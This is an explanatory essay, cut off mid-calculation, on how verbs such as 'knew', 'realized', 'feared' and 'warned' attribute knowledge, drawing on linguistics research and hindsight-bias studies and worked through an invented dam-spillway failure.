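# How language models should use "knew", "realized" and "feared" when describing what people knew

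## What do "knew", "realized" and "feared" each tell a reader?

Verbs of knowing, believing and fearing describe what is in someone's mind, and some of them also tell the reader what is true. "She knew that the bridge was closed" implies that the bridge was closed, while "she feared that the bridge was closed" leaves open whether it was. People who summarise disasters, trials and wars often have to choose among such verbs, and so do language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, when a user asks what officials knew and when. The choice can determine whom readers blame, because an official who knew that a flood was coming and did nothing looks much worse than one who feared that it might.

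Take an invented case: a dam with a concrete spillway, the channel that carries floodwater past it. An inspection finds cracks in the spillway slab. An engineer writes in a memo that the spillway "could fail in a large flood" and puts the chance at 1 in 10 over ten years. A manager reads the memo; the board does not. Fourteen months later the spillway fails. Four writers then sum up the affair:

- The company knew the spillway would fail.
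- The company realized the spillway would fail.
- The company feared the spillway would fail.
- The company was warned that the spillway could fail.

The spillway did fail, so a fact-checker who looked only at the outcome might approve all four versions. But the first writer, using "knew", credits the company with a settled, well-founded belief at some unstated time before the failure. The second, using "realized", adds that the company came to that belief at a particular moment. The third, using "feared", says only that the company thought failure was possible and unwelcome. The fourth says that somebody told the company something, but not what anyone thought of it. Only the fourth version fits the memo without further evidence, and even there it matters that the warning reached a manager and went no further.

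### Taking the clause for granted

The clause after the verb, "the spillway would fail" in the first three summaries and "the spillway could fail" in the last, is its complement. *Fact*, a 1970 paper by the linguists Kiparsky and Kiparsky, sorts English predicates by whether a speaker presupposes the complement, which means taking its truth for granted without asserting it. Verbs like "regret" are factive, because someone who says "I regret that it is raining" takes the rain for granted and comments on it. Someone who says "I suppose that it is raining" does not take the rain for granted, so verbs like "suppose" are non-factive. "True" is not factive either, because in "it is true that John is ill" the speaker asserts the illness, although nobody could sincerely say this while doubting that John was ill.

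"Know" and "realize" fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Factive verbs usually accept "the fact that", as in "I regret the fact that John is ill", but "I know the fact that John is here" is bad English. Kiparsky and Kiparsky still counted both verbs as factive because of their meaning, and addressed the exception in a footnote.

A presupposition survives when a writer negates the sentence, turns it into a question or puts it after "if". Linguists call this projection. These three sentences all presuppose that the slab was cracked: "The board did not know that the slab was cracked", "Did the board know that the slab was cracked?" and "If the board knew that the slab was cracked, it should have acted." With "believe" in place of "know", all three leave open whether it was cracked. Presuppositions project because negation and questioning affect what the speaker asserts, not what the speaker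 presupposes. To remove a presupposition, a speaker has to reject it outright, as in the Kiparskys' example "Abe didn't regret that he had forgotten; he had remembered."

Hedging a verb like "knew" also doesn't hedge the claim that follows it. "John appears to regret evicting his grandmother" casts doubt on whether he regrets the eviction, but not on whether it happened. Likewise, a writer who reports that the board "appears to have known that the slab was cracked" is cautious about what the board knew but still treats the crack as a fact. Denials can backfire in the same way. "The company did not know that the spillway would fail" may be an attempt to clear the company, but it still treats the failure as a fact that was there to be known. This is one way hindsight gets into a summary.

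Karttunen (1971), in *The Logic of English Predicate Complement Constructions*, tried to define presupposition precisely. Under logicians' existing definition, P presupposes Q if Q is true whenever P is either true or false. Karttunen thought this helped little with ordinary speech. He proposed that P presupposes Q if a speaker who asserts, denies or questions P ought to believe Q, and admitted that he had put it "rather unsuccessfully".

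Karttunen also noticed that some factive verbs may not commit a speaker to the truth of their complements after "if". A speaker who says "If I regret later that I have not told the truth" admits to not having told it. With "realize" or "find out" in place of "regret", the speaker admits only that this is possible. Karttunen named these verbs semi-factive, as Degen and Tonhauser recount in *Are there factive predicates?* (2022). "Discover", "notice" and "see" are also in this group, but he kept "know" among the full factives. So "if the manager realized that the slab was cracked" can leave a reader unsure whether the slab was cracked, where "if the manager knew" normally would not. Degen and Tonhauser's own experiments, however, cast doubt on whether factive verbs form a distinct class.

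Conditionals are still difficult. *Let's CONFER* (2025), a dataset for testing how well language models draw inferences of this kind, gives "John didn't realize he was late" as the standard pattern, in which the reader still infers that John was late despite the "didn't". The dataset focuses on "if" sentences, where it is less predictable whether such an inference holds.

"The inspection proved that the slab was cracked" and "the engineer knew that the slab was cracked" both commit the writer to the slab being cracked, but "proved" loses that commitment when negated. If the inspection did not prove that the slab was cracked, the slab may have been sound, whereas "the engineer did not know that the slab was cracked" still implies that it was cracked. Karttunen explained that to prove something to someone is to cause them to know it, and denying that this happened leaves open whether the thing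 was true. In present-day terms, "proved" entails its complement, meaning that the complement has to be true if the sentence is, but does not presuppose it. "Knew", on the usual account, does both.

The reverse combination also exists. Someone who asks "Did Joan take into account that the groom is unreliable?" is normally committed to the claim that he is unreliable. Yet Degen and Tonhauser point out that a writer can say, without contradiction, that Joan took this into account but was wrong to, because the groom is very reliable.

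### Belief and grounds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Philosophers dispute whether those conditions are enough, but "knew" in the first dam summary meets only the truth condition, which every reader can check afterwards. The engineer, the best-informed person in the story, thought the odds were nine to one that the spillway would last the decade. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, that gives a chance of about 1.2 per cent that it would fail in the 14 months in which it did. Someone who thinks that doesn't believe the spillway will fail, and the cracks justified believing only that it could.

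"Knew" is accurate when a different clause follows it. The engineer knew that the slab was cracked and that the spillway could fail in a large flood. If the manager read the memo and believed it, the manager knew both things too. Writing that the engineer "feared" the slab was cracked would be as bad as the original mistake, because it would present an inspection finding as a worry.

### A moment, and an unwelcome prospect

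"Realized" implies everything that "knew" does, and also that the person came to know it at a particular time. Anand and Korotkova, in *Facts, intentions, questions* (2024), group it with "discover", "find out", "learn" and "notice" as verbs of coming to know. On their account, these verbs presuppose that the complement is true and that the person did not believe it beforehand. Because of the second presupposition, it sounds wrong to say that children were sure someone was asleep and then "learned" from their mother that the person was asleep.

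*Today I learned*, by the same pair, breaks the process into steps. A person starts with no settled view, comes upon evidence, thinks it over, changes belief at a particular moment, and ends with a new belief. Some of the verbs also carry information about the evidence. Someone who sees a rat run off and reasons back to its cause can say "I discovered that we have rats", but not "I noticed that we have rats", because "notice" requires perception and can't describe an inference.

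A writer therefore needs more evidence to say that the manager "realized" the spillway could fail than to say that the manager "knew" it, because "realized" implies a change from not knowing to knowing. The record shows only that the manager read the memo. "On reading the memo, the manager realized that the spillway could fail" might well be true, but it would be false if the manager had already thought so for years or had read the memo and dismissed it.

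"Feared" is non-factive. Anand and Hacquard (2013), in *Epistemics and attitudes*, analyse "hope" and "fear" together. If John hopes that it is raining, he thinks rain is possible but not certain, and he would rather it rained. If he fears that it is raining, he also thinks rain is possible but not certain, but he would rather it didn't rain. Part of their evidence is a survey in which 63 speakers of French, Italian and Spanish rated sentences from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Sentences with "might" after "hope" or "fear", such as "John fears that Marie may have known her killer", averaged 5.0, while those with "must" averaged 2.6. They explain the low rating by arguing that "must" would make John certain, and that someone who is certain of something believes it rather than fears it.

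Someone who "feared" an outcome thought it was possible but not certain, and the word doesn't indicate how likely they thought it was. Palmqvist (2024), in *The Mirror Account of Hope and Fear*, quotes a 1970 definition by the philosopher J. P. Day that allows any probability, "however small (e.g. 1/1000)", so long as the person is averse to the prospect. Palmqvist also separates fearing that something will happen from feeling afraid. A parent can calmly lend a phone to a careless son while fearing that he will break it. So the engineer, who put the risk at 1 in 10, may have feared that the spillway would fail, and the word would fit equally well at 1 in 1,000 or 9 in 10. This range protects a writer who uses "feared" from the charge of inventing foresight, but it also helps anyone who wants to make a near-certainty look like a vague unease. The word is wrong for people who were certain,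 because fear of this kind requires some doubt.

"Was warned" means that someone told the hearer something. It doesn't show whether the hearer believed the message, and it doesn't reliably show that the message was true. Degen and Tonhauser cite "Doctors falsely informed my parents that I was dying", and "falsely warned" is equally good English. "The company was warned" also leaves out who gave the warning and who received it. "An engineer warned a manager that the spillway could fail" identifies both people, so a reader can see that the board is not one of them.

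### Ten common verbs

Kiparsky and Kiparsky list "be aware" as factive and "believe" and "claim" as non-factive. They list "suspect", "report", "admit" and "acknowledge" as verbs that can be either. The grammar of the complement can determine which. "They reported the enemy to have suffered a decisive defeat" leaves open whether the report was right, whereas "they reported the enemy's having suffered a decisive defeat" implies that the writer thinks it was. The table gives the ordinary sense of each verb with a "that" clause in a plain affirmative sentence. The entries for "expected" and "warned" follow general usage.

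| Verb | Does the writer vouch for the complement? | State of mind credited to the person | What else comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| knew | Yes | Settled belief with good grounds | No date for when the belief began |
| realized | Yes, though this can lapse after "if" | Settled belief from that moment on | No such belief before |
| discovered | Yes, though this can lapse after "if" | Settled belief from that moment on | New evidence, often an inference |
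| was aware | Yes | Belief held at the time | No date for when the belief began |
| believed | No | Took it to be true | Grounds may be good, bad or absent |
| suspected | Usually not | Leaned towards it without being sure | Often some evidence, short of proof |
| feared | No | Thought it possible, not certain | The prospect was unwelcome |
| expected | No | Thought it likely | Usually about the future |
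| warned | No | The speaker saw a danger; the hearer's view is open | Somebody told somebody |
| claimed | No | Put it forward as true, sincerely or not | Often a hint that the writer has doubts |

### Two meanings of "attribution"

"Warned" and "claimed" differ from the other eight because they report what somebody said. *Speech reports*, a 2019 course by Anand and Korotkova, separates such verbs of communication from verbs for a state of mind, such as "think", "believe", "expect" and "know". People use the word "attribution" for both kinds of report. Journalists use it to mean source attribution, a statement of who made a claim, as in "police said". Philosophers and psychologists who write about knowledge attribution mean a statement that someone knew something.

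A source attribution needs only a record of the person's words, such as a memo or a recording, while a knowledge attribution needs reason to think that the person held the belief and had grounds for it. The person's words are at best a clue to that. "Admitted" combines the two, since a writer who reports that the manager admitted the slab was cracked has recorded a statement and usually accepted it as true. A source attribution can also contain a knowledge attribution. Suppose the engineer later tells a reporter that the board knew about the cracks, and the reporter writes, "According to the engineer, the board knew that the slab was cracked." This accurately reports what the engineer said, but only the engineer's word supports the claim that the board knew, and according to the record the board never read the memo. Checking the quotation against the tape confirms what the engineer said,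 not what the board knew.

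## Does "knew" always commit the writer to the truth of what follows?

Writers can use "knew" for a belief they think is false. One example begins "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" and goes on to describe how two Australian doctors proved in the early 1980s that the real cause is a bacterial infection. The first sentence sounds fine, even though the writer clearly doesn't think everyone was right. Sentences like this are a problem for the usual account, under which a writer who uses "knew" is committed to the truth of what follows.

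The philosopher Allan Hazlett used this example in *The Myth of Factive Verbs* (2010) to argue that "know" isn't strictly factive, meaning that "she knows that p" can be true even when p is false. His reason was that ordinary speakers don't find such sentences improper or contradictory. Readers still normally infer p, which Hazlett attributed to conversational implicature, an inference that readers draw because they expect a speaker to be helpful. For example, "Some of the inspectors read the memo" suggests that some didn't, but the speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding "in fact, all of them did". Hazlett kept his conclusion in *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge* (2012) but described the inference as a presupposition that a speaker can cancel.

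Hazlett also wanted philosophers to stop appealing to ordinary language when they study knowledge. Turri (2011), in *Mythology of the Factive*, replied that the everyday concept of knowledge might differ from the philosophers' concept only in not requiring truth. "Knew" would then still credit a person with a belief and good grounds for it, but wouldn't guarantee that the belief was true.

### In the characters' own words

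On a rival explanation, "know" is still factive. The philosopher Richard Holton described it in 1997, before Hazlett's paper, and called it protagonist projection. A writer describes a situation in the words a character would have used. "The tourist bought a Roman coin, which turned out to be two years old" sounds natural, although the coin wasn't Roman, because "Roman coin" is what the tourist would have called it. Likewise, people before the 1980s would have said "we know that stress causes ulcers", and the writer uses their verb without agreeing that they knew.

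Buckwalter (2014), in *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*, tested this explanation in five experiments that asked people for paraphrases. In the first, participants read the ulcer sentence and chose between "Everyone thought they knew" and "Everyone really did know". Another item described a badly injured traveller who "realized she was going to die out there" but survived. In the second experiment, a biologist says she knows a crab belongs to one species when it belongs to another. Other versions of the crab story replaced "know" with "learned", "realized" or "believe".

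The "believe" version is a check, because a person with a false belief still really believes it. Anyone who answered that the biologist only "thought she believed" would be reacting to her mistake rather than to the verb. Buckwalter concluded that the non-factive uses of "know" aren't literal and that protagonist projection explains them better than Hazlett's theory does.

Some researchers reject both explanations. The philosopher Savas Tsohatzidis argued in 2012 that "know" has two senses, one factive and one not, much as "bank" has two. Buckwalter's method can't easily rule this out, because "thought they knew" would also be a fair paraphrase of a non-factive sense. Colonna Dahlman and van de Weijer (2019), in *Testing Factivity in Italian*, asked people to judge the truth of sentences containing *sa*, the Italian for "knows". They concluded that the answers fitted the two-sense theory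 and that Hazlett's theory couldn't explain them. English "know" may work differently, though.

Whichever explanation is right, readers can spot these uses only when what follows the verb is false. The traveller survived, so "she realized she was going to die" must mean that she was convinced of it. The spillway in the dam example did fail, so readers will take "the engineers knew that the spillway would fail" as a report of knowledge, even if the writer meant only that the engineers felt sure. A writer who means that should write "were convinced" instead.

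### Twenty verbs and no dividing line

Experts can argue for decades about a single example like the ulcer sentence. Degen and Tonhauser instead asked many ordinary readers about 20 verbs and verb phrases in six experiments. Earlier work had sorted the 20 as follows.

| Traditional class | Verbs and phrases | What linguists expected of the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Factive | be annoyed, discover, know, reveal, see | True in a statement, and still taken for granted in a question |
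| Optionally factive | acknowledge, admit, announce, confess, confirm, establish, hear, inform, prove | Sometimes taken for granted, sometimes not |
| Non-factive, but the complement must be true | be right, demonstrate | True in a statement, open in a question |
| Non-factive | pretend, say, suggest, think | Open in both |

Two of the experiments tested projection. Participants imagined overhearing a question at a party, such as "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?", and rated whether the speaker was certain that Julian dances salsa. In the first experiment, they moved a slider from "no" (0) to "yes" (1). If factive verbs form a distinct class, the ratings for those verbs should be clearly separate from the ratings for other verbs.

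The average scores rose without a gap from "pretend" at the bottom to "know" and "be annoyed" at the top, so they didn't separate factive verbs from the rest. "Acknowledge", "hear" and "inform", which are supposed to be only optionally factive, scored at least as high as "reveal", and "inform" also scored above "discover". A cut-off of 0.8 would make "see" (0.81) factive and "discover" (0.78) not, and there is no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.75 or 0.85. Even "think" scored higher than plain questions such as "Is Zack coming to the meeting tomorrow?", in which the speaker doesn't take it for granted that he is coming. The order of the verbs was almost the same when a second group could answer only "yes" or "no".

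The other four experiments tested whether the clause after the verb must be true if the whole sentence is true. Participants were told that "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake" is true, then rated how surely it followed that he ate it. The average for "know" was at least 0.9, but still lower than for sentences such as "Frederick managed to solve the problem", which certainly implies that he solved it. This difference disappeared when participants answered yes or no instead. Participants also judged "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake, but he didn't" less contradictory than "Madison laughed loudly and she didn't laugh". The test is strict, because any result reliably below the clearest cases counts against a verb. On some versions of the test, "know" did not logically guarantee the truth of what followed, but the inference was strong on all of them.

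Degen and Tonhauser also found no such gap in three existing collections of ratings. In one, people read "Somebody knew that a particular thing happened" and said whether the thing happened. Every rater said yes. When the sentence used "didn't know", or put the verb inside a question or an "if" clause, the average rating fell to 0.63 on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes).

Another collection, the CommitmentBank, contains sentences from newspapers, books and conversations in which the verb is negated, in a question or in a similar setting. There, the clauses after "suspect" ranked just above those after "know". This may be because people often write "never suspected that" about things that turned out to be true. "The manager never suspected that the slab was cracked" seems to treat the crack as a fact, although "suspected" on its own does not.

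Writers can also use "not aware that" without accepting that what follows is true. Degen and Tonhauser quote a real sentence saying that "Mrs London is not aware that there have ever been signs erected" on a certain route. The writer isn't conceding that there were signs. Lawyers and officials often use the phrase to deny something politely. A summariser who changes "the company is not aware that anyone raised concerns" to "the company did not know that anyone had raised concerns" may therefore turn a denial into an admission that somebody did.

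### Readers fill in what they already believe

Part of the variation comes from what the reader already believes. *Prior Beliefs Modulate Projection* (Degen and Tonhauser, 2021) used the same 20 verbs and the same party, but gave participants a fact first. Before the question about whether Julian dances salsa, some read that Julian is Cuban and others that he is German. Participants also rated how likely the verb's complement (here, "Julian dances salsa") was to be true, given the fact.

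Participants took the speaker to be more certain of the complement when it seemed more likely. Certainty ratings averaged 0.14 higher on the 0-to-1 scale when participants were given the fact that made the complement more likely. Participants' own estimates of the complement's likelihood predicted their certainty ratings better than the group's average estimate did. In a second experiment, where different people rated likelihood and certainty, the increase was 0.18. A 2025 follow-up by the same pair, *Projection inferences*, analysed data from 505 participants and found the effect for each of the 20 verbs separately.

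A speaker's apparent politics can have the same influence. Degen and Tonhauser describe an earlier study by Taylor Mahler that used sentences such as "Ben doesn't know that Obama improved the American economy". Readers took the speaker to be more committed to the claim about Obama when she was at a College Democrats meeting than at a College Republicans meeting. Alexandra Lorson's study of the verb "stop" and gender stereotypes found no such effect, so the influence may not extend to every kind of presupposition or background belief.

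None of these experiments used an outcome that readers already knew, but the results suggest how such an outcome would affect them. "The spillway will fail" was an unlikely claim before the flood, but afterwards every reader is certain that it failed, so readers will probably think that the writer takes the failure for granted, whatever the verb. That is harmless in itself, because the spillway did fail, but it means that "knew" no longer stands out from other verbs. A reader who already accepts the complement has no reason to stop at the verb and ask whether anyone had the belief, or the grounds for it, at the time. This is an inference from the experiments, and it is separate from the "knew it all along" effect, in which people overestimate what they or others could have foreseen.

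### Sharp uses behind blurred averages

The smooth range of averages doesn't prove that factivity itself comes in degrees. Grove and White, in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge in gradient inference*, draw a comparison with "running" in "my uncle is running the race". Some hearers will picture an athlete and others an organiser. If asked to rate the uncle as a manager out of 10, the first group might answer 2 and the second 8, giving an average of 5 that hardly anyone would choose.

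The same could be true of "confirm" or "discover". Suppose each use of a verb is either factive or not, and that readers treat a share *v* of uses as factive and otherwise give the complement a probability *w* from general knowledge. A share *v* of their answers should then lie near 1 and the rest near *w*. If the verb instead only makes the complement more likely by some degree, every answer should lie near *v* + (1 − *v*)*w*. Both hypotheses predict the same average, so only the spread of individual answers can distinguish them. With *v* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.5, the average is 0.8 on both, but on the first hypothesis 60 per cent of answers are near 1 and 40 per cent near 0.5, while on the second they are all near 0.8.

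Grove and White therefore fitted statistical models to the individual answers from the 2021 salsa experiment, using a score that rewards accurate prediction and penalises complexity. In the best model, each use of a verb was either factive or not, while general knowledge varied by degrees. The model that let both vary by degrees scored worst, largely because it predicted too many answers in the middle of the scale. The same model scored best on a repeat of the experiment with 288 participants and in two smaller studies where the complement was just "a particular thing happened" or "X happened", so participants could make little use of general knowledge.

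This is good evidence that each use of a verb is either factive or not, but it doesn't show that factive verbs form a sharply defined class, and Grove and White treat the two questions as independent. Verbs can still differ in how often readers take them as factive. Grove's course notes, *Exploring additional dimensions*, put that probability high for "know" and "discover", low for "think" and "say", and in between for "confirm" and "prove". The models also don't show where the two readings come from. The verb might have two senses, as Tsohatzidis thinks, or the reading might depend on the grammar or the topic of conversation.

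The difference matters most to a writer with intermediate verbs such as "confirm". If a headline reads "Did the inspection confirm that the slab was cracked?", some readers will take the crack as a fact and others won't, rather than all being mildly inclined to believe the slab was cracked. Neither group is likely to notice that others read the headline differently.

### Realizing something that isn't so

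*Why regret and realize can embed false beliefs* (Zhu 2025) collects published examples in which verbs of discovery, such as "realize", introduce a falsehood. These verbs seem to require truth as much as "know" does, since we can't say "It is not raining, but John realizes that it is raining". But in one of the published examples, John wrongly believes that he has fatally wounded someone, and he "realized that he was a murderer". "Came to know that he was a murderer" would be unacceptable there. In another, Mary wrongly thinks it is Sunday and realizes that she can stay in bed.

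A writer can follow "knew" or "realized" with something false only after reporting the mistaken belief. For example, a writer who has said only that John had never killed anyone can't continue "However, he realized that he was a murderer". That continuation is acceptable if the writer has also said that John believed he had inflicted a fatal wound.

Zhu explains this by giving the two verbs different meanings. "Know" presupposes that its complement is true. "Realize" asserts that the person now believes the complement, and presupposes something about what the person believed before. Any requirement that the complement be true applies within that earlier state of mind. Presuppositions inside a report of belief normally suggest two things. "John believes that it has stopped raining" suggests both that it was raining and that John thinks it was. On the theory Zhu adopts, only the suggestion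 about what John thinks comes from the meaning of the words. Readers add the other by default, and drop it when they have learned from the text that the person's beliefs were wrong.

The line between the verbs is less clear than this suggests. In 2011 the linguist Márta Abrusán published an example about a paranoid man who wrongly thinks the police are watching him. It continues, "he knows they are listening to his phone calls". Here "know" follows a false belief, where Zhu's account should exclude it. Abrusán said at the time that the sentence reports the man's feeling of knowledge in his own terms, and that "know" is still factive.

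Abrusán has since gone further, arguing that so-called factive verbs don't entail the truth of their complements at all. She draws on Hungarian, where the same verb can be factive or not depending on grammar and context. In her view, these verbs convey that the person's attitude rests on a certain type of evidence. Readers usually assume that the writer accepts the complement too, but grammar or context can cancel that assumption. Her proposal makes "know" similar to evidentials, which mark how someone came by a piece of information. It would also explain why "everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" implies that doctors had more than a hunch, even though they were wrong.

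### What "believed" suggests

An editor who worries about "knew" may change it to "believed", which makes no claim about truth but can suggest that the belief was false. Someone who says "John believes that I have a sister" seems to be saying that she has none, since otherwise she would have said "knows". Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition, and a 2008 paper by Emmanuel Chemla analyses how it arises.

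Readers expect a writer to choose the verb that presupposes more, as long as the presupposition holds. A writer who chooses a weaker verb than "knew" therefore seems unwilling to take what follows for granted, but may simply be unsure whether it is true. Readers will conclude that it is false only if they also assume that the writer knows whether it is true. They can safely assume this when the claim is that the writer has a sister, and they will often assume it of someone who summarises an affair after the investigation has ended.

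Grove and White encountered something similar. Their models fit the answers for "think" poorly, and they suspected that readers were inferring that its complement was false. Allowing for such inferences considerably improved their best model, which still ranked first. The evidence is indirect, because participants rated only whether the speaker was certain, and a "no" might mean that the speaker had no idea. In any case, the hint of falsity is weaker than a presupposition. In *Facts, Factives, and Contrafactives*, Holton finds no clear example in English, French or German of a verb for a state of mind that presupposes the falsity of its complement.

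In the dam case, "the engineer believed that the slab was cracked" could make readers think that the slab was sound, or that the writer doubts the inspection. Either would be unfair to the engineer. "Believed, correctly, that the slab was cracked" makes clear that it was, but still suggests that the engineer was guessing. The inspection found the cracks, so "knew" is accurate.

### What a writer can rely on

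In a plain affirmative sentence, if nothing nearby casts doubt on the claim after "knew", readers will take "knew that the slab was cracked" to mean that it was cracked. The theorists disagree about whether this inference comes from the meaning of "know", from one of its two senses or from a default assumption, but they all expect readers to draw it. A writer who isn't prepared to vouch for the claim should therefore use another verb. For people who were sure but wrong, "were convinced that" is accurate on every theory and doesn't depend on readers noticing that the sentence reflects those people's point of view rather than the writer's.

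"Knew" less reliably commits the writer to the truth of what follows when it appears in a negative, a question or an "if" clause. The safest course is to state the fact in a separate sentence, as in "The slab was cracked. The board did not know." With "believed", it is also safest to say whether the belief was true, so that readers don't have to guess from the verb.

None of these theories justifies writing "the company knew the spillway would fail". Even if Hazlett is right that knowledge doesn't require truth, it may still require belief and good grounds, as Turri's reply allows. If the writer is borrowing the company's own words, somebody there must have been ready to say "we know it will fail", but the engineer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10. If "knew" signals a type of evidence, as Abrusán proposes, the evidence here was only a set of cracks and a memo saying that the spillway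 could fail.

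## How can "knew" turn hindsight into foresight?

"The company knew the spillway would fail" describes an unstated time before the failure. With the time included, the sentence has the form "S knew at time t that p", where S is the company and p is the claim that the spillway would fail. On the traditional analysis, p must be true, and S must have believed it at t and had good grounds for it then.

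Once the spillway has failed, "the spillway would fail" counts as true of any earlier date, even one before anybody had looked at the slab. But the failure hadn't happened yet, so it can't have been among anyone's grounds for belief then, and it doesn't by itself establish what anyone believed. A writer who says someone "knew" the spillway would fail still asserts that the claim was true, that the person believed it, and that they had grounds for believing it.

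The mistake is hard to catch. If a summary claimed that the company knew the spillway would hold, any reader could see that something was wrong. But when the clause after "knew" is true, a reader has to check the record to discover that the company didn't believe it or lacked grounds for it.

Saying "the company knew" without saying when can also mislead readers. Suppose that on the night of the flood, twenty minutes before the spillway failed, a gate operator saw slabs lifting and shouted that it was going. Somebody at the company knew for those twenty minutes that the spillway would fail. A reader told only that "the company knew" may think it knew for the whole fourteen months after the memo.

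### From the memo to the summary

The dam record can go wrong in other ways as a writer shortens it, without the writer inventing anything.

The word "knew" can turn a probability into a certainty. The engineer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10 over ten years. If a hundred engineers wrote the same memo about a hundred dams with the same cracks, and the estimate was sound, about ten of the spillways would fail within the decade. Reporters would find the memos in those ten companies' files and write that each company knew. Nobody would open the other ninety files. But all hundred engineers had the same evidence and the same opinion of it, and what they thought when they wrote can't depend on which spillways failed later.

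A writer can turn hindsight into foresight by changing "a risk of failure" to "the failure". The risk existed when the manager read about it, so "the manager knew of the risk of failure" is accurate if the manager believed the memo. But the failure was one event on one night, which nobody could have singled out fourteen months earlier, so it is inaccurate to write that "the manager knew about the failure for fourteen months".

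"The company knew" can also attribute what a manager read in a memo to a board that did not read it. The phrase can even combine things that no single person knew. Suppose a forecaster in another office expected a record flood that spring but had never heard of the cracks. "The company knew that a record flood was heading for a cracked spillway" would then be misleading, because nobody at the company had that thought.

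The same shortcuts can favour the company. "Some staff had concerns about the condition of the spillway" leaves out the cracks that the inspection found and doesn't mention that "some staff" included the manager.

### Hindsight in the narrator's voice

Writers don't have to pretend not to know the ending. In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that historians constantly describe events by what came later. His best-known example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". Nobody could have written that in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto called these narrative sentences, which describe an earlier event in light of a later one, and he thought history couldn't do without them. Even a perfect witness who wrote down everything as it happened could not have recorded that a thirty-year war was starting.

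"The inspector found the cracks that would destroy the spillway fourteen months later" is an acceptable narrative sentence because the hindsight belongs to the narrator. "The inspector found cracks that he knew would destroy the spillway" attributes that knowledge to the inspector, which requires evidence from the time. Likewise, the Bohemian rebels who threw the emperor's officials out of a window in Prague began the Thirty Years War without knowing it.

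### How people judge once they know the ending

Keeping the narrator's knowledge apart from the character's is surprisingly hard. Psychologists call this difficulty hindsight bias, or the "knew it all along" effect. In *Hindsight bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event, and count more than 800 papers on it.

Much of that work goes back to three experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. A medical journal reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). In the first experiment, Israeli students read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read an extra sentence giving a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory or one of two kinds of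 stalemate. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been.

Among the English-speaking students, those who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the estimates were 21.3 per cent among those who read no ending and 38.4 per cent among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, across four events and several groups of students. In all 24, the students who read an outcome rated it more probable than those who read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

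The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students rated its relevance from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.78 among those who read that the British had won, 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who read no ending. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but obscure and open to several meanings before it. This affects summaries before anyone chooses a verb, because a writer who knows the spillway failed will pick out the memo about cracks from a thousand others that seemed just as urgent at the time.

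The other two experiments are closer to what a summariser does. Eighty students read an ending and then answered as they would have if they hadn't known it. They still gave the reported outcome an average of 9.2 points more than students who hadn't known it. Another 94 students guessed what people at other universities had answered without knowing the ending. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who hadn't. Someone who reads about a disaster and then describes what the officials expected is in the same position as the students who had read an ending.

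Crediting other people with one's own information is also known as the curse of knowledge. *In Our Shoes or the Protagonist's?*, by Gonnerman, Poag and colleagues, distinguishes it from protagonist projection, in which a writer borrows the character's words. A writer under the curse of knowledge instead attributes their own information to the character, and may not notice.

In a further study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found that people also misremembered their own predictions. Participants estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered higher figures than they had given for events they thought had happened, and lower figures for those they thought had not. An engineer who tells an inquiry "I always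 knew it would go" may be sincere, but her memo may still be a better guide to what she thought at the time.

Hindsight bias can explain only part of a false "knew". In the first experiment, reading an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it, on average. That would raise a 1 in 10 chance to about 18 per cent, and even the largest increase that Fischhoff found, a factor of 3.5, would raise it only to 28 per cent. Only 2.1 per cent of the students who read an ending rated it as certain to have happened. So if the engineer saw a 1 in 10 risk, a writer with typical hindsight bias might think that the engineer saw nearly a 1 in 5 risk. "Knew it would fail" implies far more certainty than that, and the difference comes from the choice of verb.

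Direct replications have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (FORRT), an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), by Seda and colleagues, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. It found no significant difference, and only a small effect (0.12) when the team pooled all the comparisons. Both failures also studied depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent of each other. According to FORRT, Chen's team also successfully repeated a related experiment on judgements about the future, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40. Hindsight bias is probably real, given how many other studies have found it, but the 10.8 points from 1975 may not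 be typical.

Warning people about hindsight bias may not remove it. *I knew it all along*, a later discussion of the research, describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff told participants about the bias and asked them to avoid it, but they still showed it. The consequences can be serious in court, where knowing the outcome may lead jurors to overestimate what a defendant knew beforehand (Gross and Bayen, 2017).

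### When the outcome is evidence of what someone thought

Inferring what someone believed from what later happened is not always biased, though. Suppose the memo has been lost, and a writer knows only that an engineer inspected the slab. Before hearing about the failure, the writer thinks it equally likely that the engineer put the chance of failure at 0.9 or at 0.1. Suppose also that the engineer is well calibrated, so things she gives a 0.9 chance happen nine times in ten, and things she gives a 0.1 chance one time in ten.

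In 200 such cases, she would be at 0.9 in 100 of them, and 90 of those spillways would fail. She would be at 0.1 in the other 100, and 10 of those would fail. So 90 of the 100 failures come from cases where she was at 0.9. After a failure, the probability that she was at 0.9 is therefore

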